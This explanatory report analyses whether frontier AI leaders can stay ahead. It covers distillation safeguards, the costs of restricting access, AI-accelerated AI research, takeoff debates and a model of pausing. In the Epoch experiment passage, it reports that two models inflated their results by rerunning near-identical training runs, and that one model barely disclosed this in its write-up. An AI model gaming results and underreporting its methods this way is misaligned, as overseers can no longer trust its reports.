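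The delay has other plausible causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion weights, four times as many as the existing model Zhipu used to build GLM-5.4, its stopgap release of 23 November. Training a much larger model often takes longer than planned. Zhipu has also been starting up a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, which could cause delays too. People close to a company may also prefer to blame a late product on foreign restrictions.

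The timing does fit, however, because Anthropic introduced much of its new protection in late August and September, when a model due in November would probably have been approaching the stage at which another model's answers are most useful. Moonshot's switch to learning from Google's and Meta's models is better evidence than anyone's opinion about the cause of a delay, since a company would have little reason to switch if it could still get what it wanted from Claude and GPT. But the report of the switch also comes from an anonymous source, and switching is a way for a follower to limit the damage. Moonshot loses only the time it takes to switch and whatever it could have learned from Claude and GPT but can't learn from Google's and Meta's models.

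Moonshot's published results don't yet show a slowdown. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the closed frontier than Kimi K3 had been. But Moonshot could have gathered much of the training data before the safeguards took effect. In September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, about seven times its February count. The next major model, Kimi K4, would be a better test of the safeguards, but the new chip rule is also likely to delay it, which would make the two effects hard to separate.

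Comparing developers could help separate the two causes. Moonshot is especially exposed to the chip rule because it trains on rented computers abroad, while Zhipu has some computing power of its own. DeepSeek had far fewer detected exchanges with Claude than Moonshot did. If DeepSeek kept to its schedule while developers that relied more on distillation fell behind, and if Zhipu's delays began before the chip rule took effect, there would be much stronger evidence that the safeguards caused the delays. For now, the Reuters story makes it likely that safeguards have caused some delay, but it gives no basis for estimating how many months they have added to the American lead.

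### What restriction costs the leader

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing paid requests from distillers that amounted to trillions of tokens. It acknowledges that a company has an incentive to do nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers pay their bills. Refusing the revenue avoids helping a competitor improve, but the company that refuses it shares that benefit with other companies. Suppose turning distillers away costs a company 10 in lost sales but slows foreign rivals, which is worth 6 to that company and 6 to each of three American competitors. The benefit to the four companies totals 24, well above the 10 in lost sales, but the company that acted ends up 4 worse off.

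Governments can reduce this problem by helping companies act together. Sokhansanj suggests antitrust guidance that would let competitors share information about fraudulent accounts without fear of prosecution. For longer delays, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon compensate companies for lost sales with an "overmatch premium". That might persuade a company to wait, but it could still lose customers and researchers during months without public sales, and they might not come back.

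Safeguards also block honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum warns that their requests can look just like a distiller's. Anthropic says its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one request in a thousand, but honest requests are so much more common that even a rate this low can block more of them than of distillers' requests. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 1,000 come from distillers, and its filter catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of the rest. It would block 900 requests from distillers and 999 from honest customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers pay for requests that are wrongly blocked.

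Badly drafted laws could also hurt researchers. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale extraction, but worries that a broad law would criminalise ordinary academic testing of models. Such a law could also stop American developers from using distillation while foreign ones carried on. Congress could avoid much of this by targeting fraud and large-scale extraction, though companies would still have to guess which unusual customers were committing fraud.

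Limiting a model to selected partners, or to the American military, excludes most allies and most of the people who defend computer systems. This is a serious problem if the model is good at finding software flaws. A small hospital's security team might have to wait until a comparable model is on public sale, when attackers can use it too. Supporters of a limited release can argue that the partners fix widely used software, which also protects people who never use the model. A company can also add trusted defenders over time, including foreign ones. But checking each applicant takes work, and small organisations without connections are likely to get access last.

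Customers who can't get an American model may build on a trailing developer's open model instead. Chinese developers could then gain users, outside improvements and influence over technical standards even while their models are months behind. Airbnb and Cursor, the best-known American customers of Chinese models, could buy American ones, however, and still built on Qwen and Kimi, which they could modify for their own purposes. Anthropic's bans mostly affect Chinese-owned companies, many of which would probably favour Chinese models anyway. Restrictions that cover everyone carry a greater risk, because they would also turn away customers in countries such as India or Brazil who have no strong preference for either side.

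A leader that stops releasing its best models lets rivals catch up with what the public can buy. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1 two months after Fable was released. If American companies had released nothing better in the meantime, Moonshot would have been offering free weights for a model as good as any the public could buy.

The leader could respond by holding back its best model and releasing one just good enough to stay ahead. It would still earn money while revealing less. This works for a company with no close competitors, but several American companies are within months of one another, and each can take customers from the others by releasing a better model sooner. A company that waited for Moonshot to get close would probably lose business to Google or OpenAI first.

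### Why wide access also lets rivals in

Distillers, like other customers, want good answers to hard questions. Allouah and colleagues describe a trade-off for the provider, because the outputs that make a model more useful also make it easier to imitate. A company could give everyone worse answers, but its paying customers would notice. Otherwise it has to distinguish distillers from other customers by who they are and how they behave.

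Preventing rivals from distilling a model gets harder as the company's business grows. Suppose a company sells 100 trillion tokens a month, an invented figure. The roughly 4 billion tokens needed to distil R1 would be one part in 25,000 of a month's sales. To keep a rival from getting that many, the company would have to identify a tiny fraction of its traffic, sent by people who are trying to look like ordinary customers. Screening strict enough to catch nearly all of them would also turn away many of the customers whose payments fund its next model.

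Even a company that identified every customer correctly would not control what they did with the model's answers. Programmers publish code that Claude wrote, and people post chatbot conversations online. The Zhipu and Moonshot campaigns suggest that followers prefer data they have chosen themselves, but public text still contains some of the leader's work. Restricting access to fifty vetted partners under strict contracts could prevent most of this leakage. However, fifty partners are unlikely to bring in enough money to fund frontier research unless they are governments or very large companies.

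Restrictions can benefit a leader even if they don't keep every rival out, because it may be enough to make the leader's outputs slower and more expensive to collect. But a rival will pay no more for them than its best alternative would cost, whether that is hiring experts to write examples or distilling a model with weaker protection. Anthropic urges other developers to adopt defences too, because distillers can otherwise move to whichever model is easiest to copy. American companies could agree to protect their closed models equally well, but they could not withdraw open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A follower can distil one of those on its own machines, and the developer cannot cut off its access.

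## Would AI that does AI research let the leader pull away?

If a company used its best model only to build better ones, rivals would have no outputs to distil. If each model also helped the company build the next one sooner, its lead could keep growing without the public seeing it. People debated a version of this idea long before AI could do any research.

### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts in late 2008 about whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. They debated it again in person in 2011 and still disagreed.

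Hanson argued from economic history that growth comes from a great many innovations, and that every inventor relies far more on other people's than on their own. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with gears, which led to steam engines and then railways. Farming and industry each raised growth enormously, but both spread, and the places that started first did not end up owning everything. Hanson expected intelligent machines to need a huge stock of knowledge and many specialised tools, too many for one team to produce. A project that refused to trade with others or copy them would fall behind those that traded and copied. Since rivals could get most of the same knowledge and tools, he expected any lead to stay modest.

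Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide because inventors' brains had hardly changed during it, whereas an AI that could improve its own design would also get better at making improvements. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, a hundred initial improvements lead to 900 more and then progress stops, but at an average of 1.1 it never stops. Yudkowsky also argued that evolution had made human brains out of ape brains with fairly modest changes, so small changes in design could produce large gains in ability. A project only slightly ahead when its system began improving itself might therefore do in days what would take its rivals years. It would have little reason to share its discoveries, and they might not work in other designs even if it did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky called the subject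 an open problem.

The history of AI techniques since then looks much more like Hanson's account. DeepSeek built R1 with techniques devised in several countries, and American developers soon adopted some of DeepSeek's own. But people did nearly all of that research, so it doesn't test Yudkowsky's prediction about what happens once AI does the research. His fastest scenarios, which took weeks or even hours, look unlikely while a frontier model takes months to train in an enormous data centre.

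### The argument today

In the current version of the argument, AI speeds up AI research without having to rewrite itself. A company trains a model, keeps it internal, and has many copies of it write code, run experiments and propose new methods. This work produces a better model sooner, and the company uses that one for research too. Followers can't query the internal model or read about what it discovered. By the time they can buy access to it, the company is working with its successor.

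Anthropic argues that computing power strengthens this cycle because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to better methods. It expects that as models do more of the research, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Amodei thinks this cycle is the main reason progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026.

However, faster research lets a leader pull away only if the leader speeds up by more than its followers do, or if they start learning less from it.

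### How much AI speeds up research now

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic, a leading AI company, for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

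Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that guess, if Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help.

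Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In a confidential version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. The redactions are some evidence for the secrecy part of the argument, since Anthropic evidently believes rivals could use what METR saw.

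METR compared Anthropic with its own past, though, not with its rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when its weights came out in November 2026, a year after Anthropic's acceleration began. If a follower's lag stays constant, any acceleration by the leader is matched by the follower a few months later. Judging by released models, Chinese developers have apparently sped up too, though the leading companies may be further ahead with models they haven't released.

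METR also estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes 50 per cent of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long people take changed the doubling time by no more than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

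Models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious limitation for research, because choosing what to work on takes judgement, and a researcher may not learn for months whether the choice was right.

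In October, OpenAI's agents finished without help 46 per cent of the real research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, so these figures don't mean that agents could do 46 per cent of all such work.

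Finishing tasks that somebody else has chosen is also easier than inventing a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that asked two models to do a whole research project. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a post-training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human-invented method, unseen by either model, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved at best 35 per cent of the human method's gain, and only 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

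Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up. A company that used such a model would have to check everything the model reported, which would take up some of the time saved.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, and Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments, so neither matched the paper. For these models, knowing about an idea was not enough to make it work, which is some evidence that a leader might keep part of its advantage even if its methods leak. However, Epoch tested only one invention, and the leading companies have better models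 than the ones it could use.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasters looking at this kind of evidence still disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the group's forecasts much earlier, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Its forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The group puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

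The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

A leader's advantage depends on how quickly AI takes over AI research, as well as when. If this happens gradually between now and 2040, followers will have many chances to learn what works. If it happens within a year, a six-month lead could cover half of the transition.

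### Why a constant lag can mean a growing difference

A leader may be pulling away even if the lag in months doesn't show it. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a leader's horizon is about 3.2 times (2^(6 ÷ 3.6)) as long as that of a follower six months behind. The table illustrates this by continuing the trend for a year from METR's figure of 27 hours. It is not a forecast.

| | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Difference |
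|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 27 hours | 8.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| One year later | 272 hours | 86 hours | 186 hours |

The follower is six months behind in both rows, but the difference between the two horizons has grown tenfold. In working time, the leader's model could by then take on projects of almost seven weeks, and the follower's could take on projects of about two weeks. The ratio between the horizons stays at 3.2 only if the doubling time stays constant. If horizons began to double every two months, a six-month lag would make the ratio eight.

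It isn't clear how much these extra hours are worth. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. The time horizon is measured in hours, which may not be an even scale either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

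OpenAI's figures avoid some of this difficulty because they measure performance on the work itself. A developer whose agents were seven months behind OpenAI's would have had OpenAI's March success rates in October. OpenAI's agents would have succeeded twice as often as that developer's on two-to-four-hour tasks and 2.7 times as often on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same lag would have produced a larger relative gap on the longer tasks, which a company most needs to automate if it wants its models to work without supervision.

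### What could still close the gap

Followers can automate research too. Their models are only months behind, and a follower whose own model isn't good enough can download a better open-weight one or pay for the leader's public model. The follower would get less help than the leader gets from its internal model, but it would be working on easier problems, because somebody has already shown they can be solved.

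The need for compute limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a research project spends 40 per cent of its time waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. This makes an overnight explosion in AI progress less likely, but it doesn't by itself help a follower, which has fewer chips and so waits longer for the same experiments. Followers would benefit if the leader's extra experiments began to yield diminishing returns.

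Theft would matter more than it does now, because someone who stole the weights of a model that could do research would gain a research staff as well as a product. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies, and the stolen model would soon be out of date. But a thief who used it well might be able to develop the next model without stealing again.

Automating AI research could make employees who leave either more or less useful to a rival. If agents make most of the discoveries, a departing engineer may know less about how the company's methods work. But agents leave written records of what they tried and why, including much that human researchers never write down. An employee who had read those records would know more than any one researcher does today, and a spy could copy them.

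### What happens if the leader slows down

Even a leader that could pull away might choose to slow down for safety, and would then want to know how quickly it would lose its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, built a mathematical model of this. It puts capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Let *L* be the leader's capability, *F* the follower's and *t* the time in months. With the main inputs filled in, the follower progresses at the rate

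d*F*/d*t* = *b* × 2^(*t* ÷ 12) × 10^*F* + *d* × (*L* − *F*).

The first part is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at *b*, doubles every year as the follower gets more compute, and also rises tenfold as the follower's AI improves from 0 to 1. The second part is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. It closes a share *d* of the gap each month and stops if the follower gets ahead. At the start, the follower's own research adds 0.0014 to its capability each month and diffusion adds 0.0062, or 81 per cent of the total.

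Most of the inputs are judgements or assumptions.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Time to catch a leader that stops | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Leader's time from 0 to 1 at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgement |
| Growth in compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
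| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of better AI on research | Tenfold from 0 to 1 | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the gap closed by diffusion | 10.6% a month | Fitted to the lag and the catch-up time |

A follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops, because diffusion fades as there is less left to learn. This is easiest to see if the follower's own research has a constant speed, which turns Gan's equation into the stable-lag model used earlier for the gap between leaders and followers. Suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower gains 1 unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. When the leader stops, the gap falls to 3.5 units after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.8 after nine. The time to close it completely is

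ln(1 + *d* × *G* ÷ *b*) ÷ *d*,

where *G* is the gap when the leader stops. With *d* at 0.133 and *b* at 0.2, that comes to twelve months.

Gan's model takes this twelve-month figure as an input rather than deriving it. The model calculates how much of the follower's progress must come from diffusion if both of the AI Futures Project's judgements are right. That share depends heavily on the lag. In the constant-speed version, it is 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month one.

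Gan's main case also seems to set the follower's research speed too low for China. In that case, the follower researches at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which is what the leader could manage with 1.7 per cent of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, which by Gan's rule would give them about 32 per cent of the leader's speed. Gan also tried followers at 27 and 42 per cent, which took 9.1 and 7.6 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If Epoch's estimate is right, an American pause might therefore be safe for eight or nine months instead of twelve.

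A leader can slow down a lot without being overtaken, as long as its research stays at least as fast as the follower's own. In the main case, it could cut the share of its compute spent on improving capabilities from 50 per cent to about 0.9 per cent and stay in front. At 0.5 per cent, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months. But even at about 0.9 per cent, the follower ends up almost level, so the leader would have hardly any time to react to a surprise. At 5 per cent, it would always have at least four and a half months to react.

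Whether slowing down makes the world safer depends on what the follower does and on when the leader slows. Gan assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if the leader develops AI at full speed with no rival. With a follower racing as well, the chance is 80 per cent, and a twelve-month pause that the leader spends on safety research cuts it to 29 per cent. That result depends on the danger from both countries ending as soon as one of them reaches 1. If the follower's development stays dangerous until it gets there too, the pause only cuts the risk from 99 to 94 per cent. A monthly limit on the leader's risk raises the chance of catastrophe to 97 per cent in Gan's main case, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when the models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

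If both countries agree to pause, the capability gap stays the same, but compute keeps growing. A follower that secretly broke the agreement at the start would need twelve months to catch up. If it broke the agreement after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the faster each side has to detect cheating, which costs more. With Gan's invented values for what each country would gain from an agreement and pay for inspections, both would keep it going for about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections would extend that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it would rule out any agreement.

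Gan also used the model to compare two kinds of restriction. If the leader halved diffusion, for example through better security, a follower would need 14.9 months instead of 12 to catch up after the leader stopped. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, would increase the time to 13.3 months. Gan did not estimate what either measure would cost or whether a government could achieve it.
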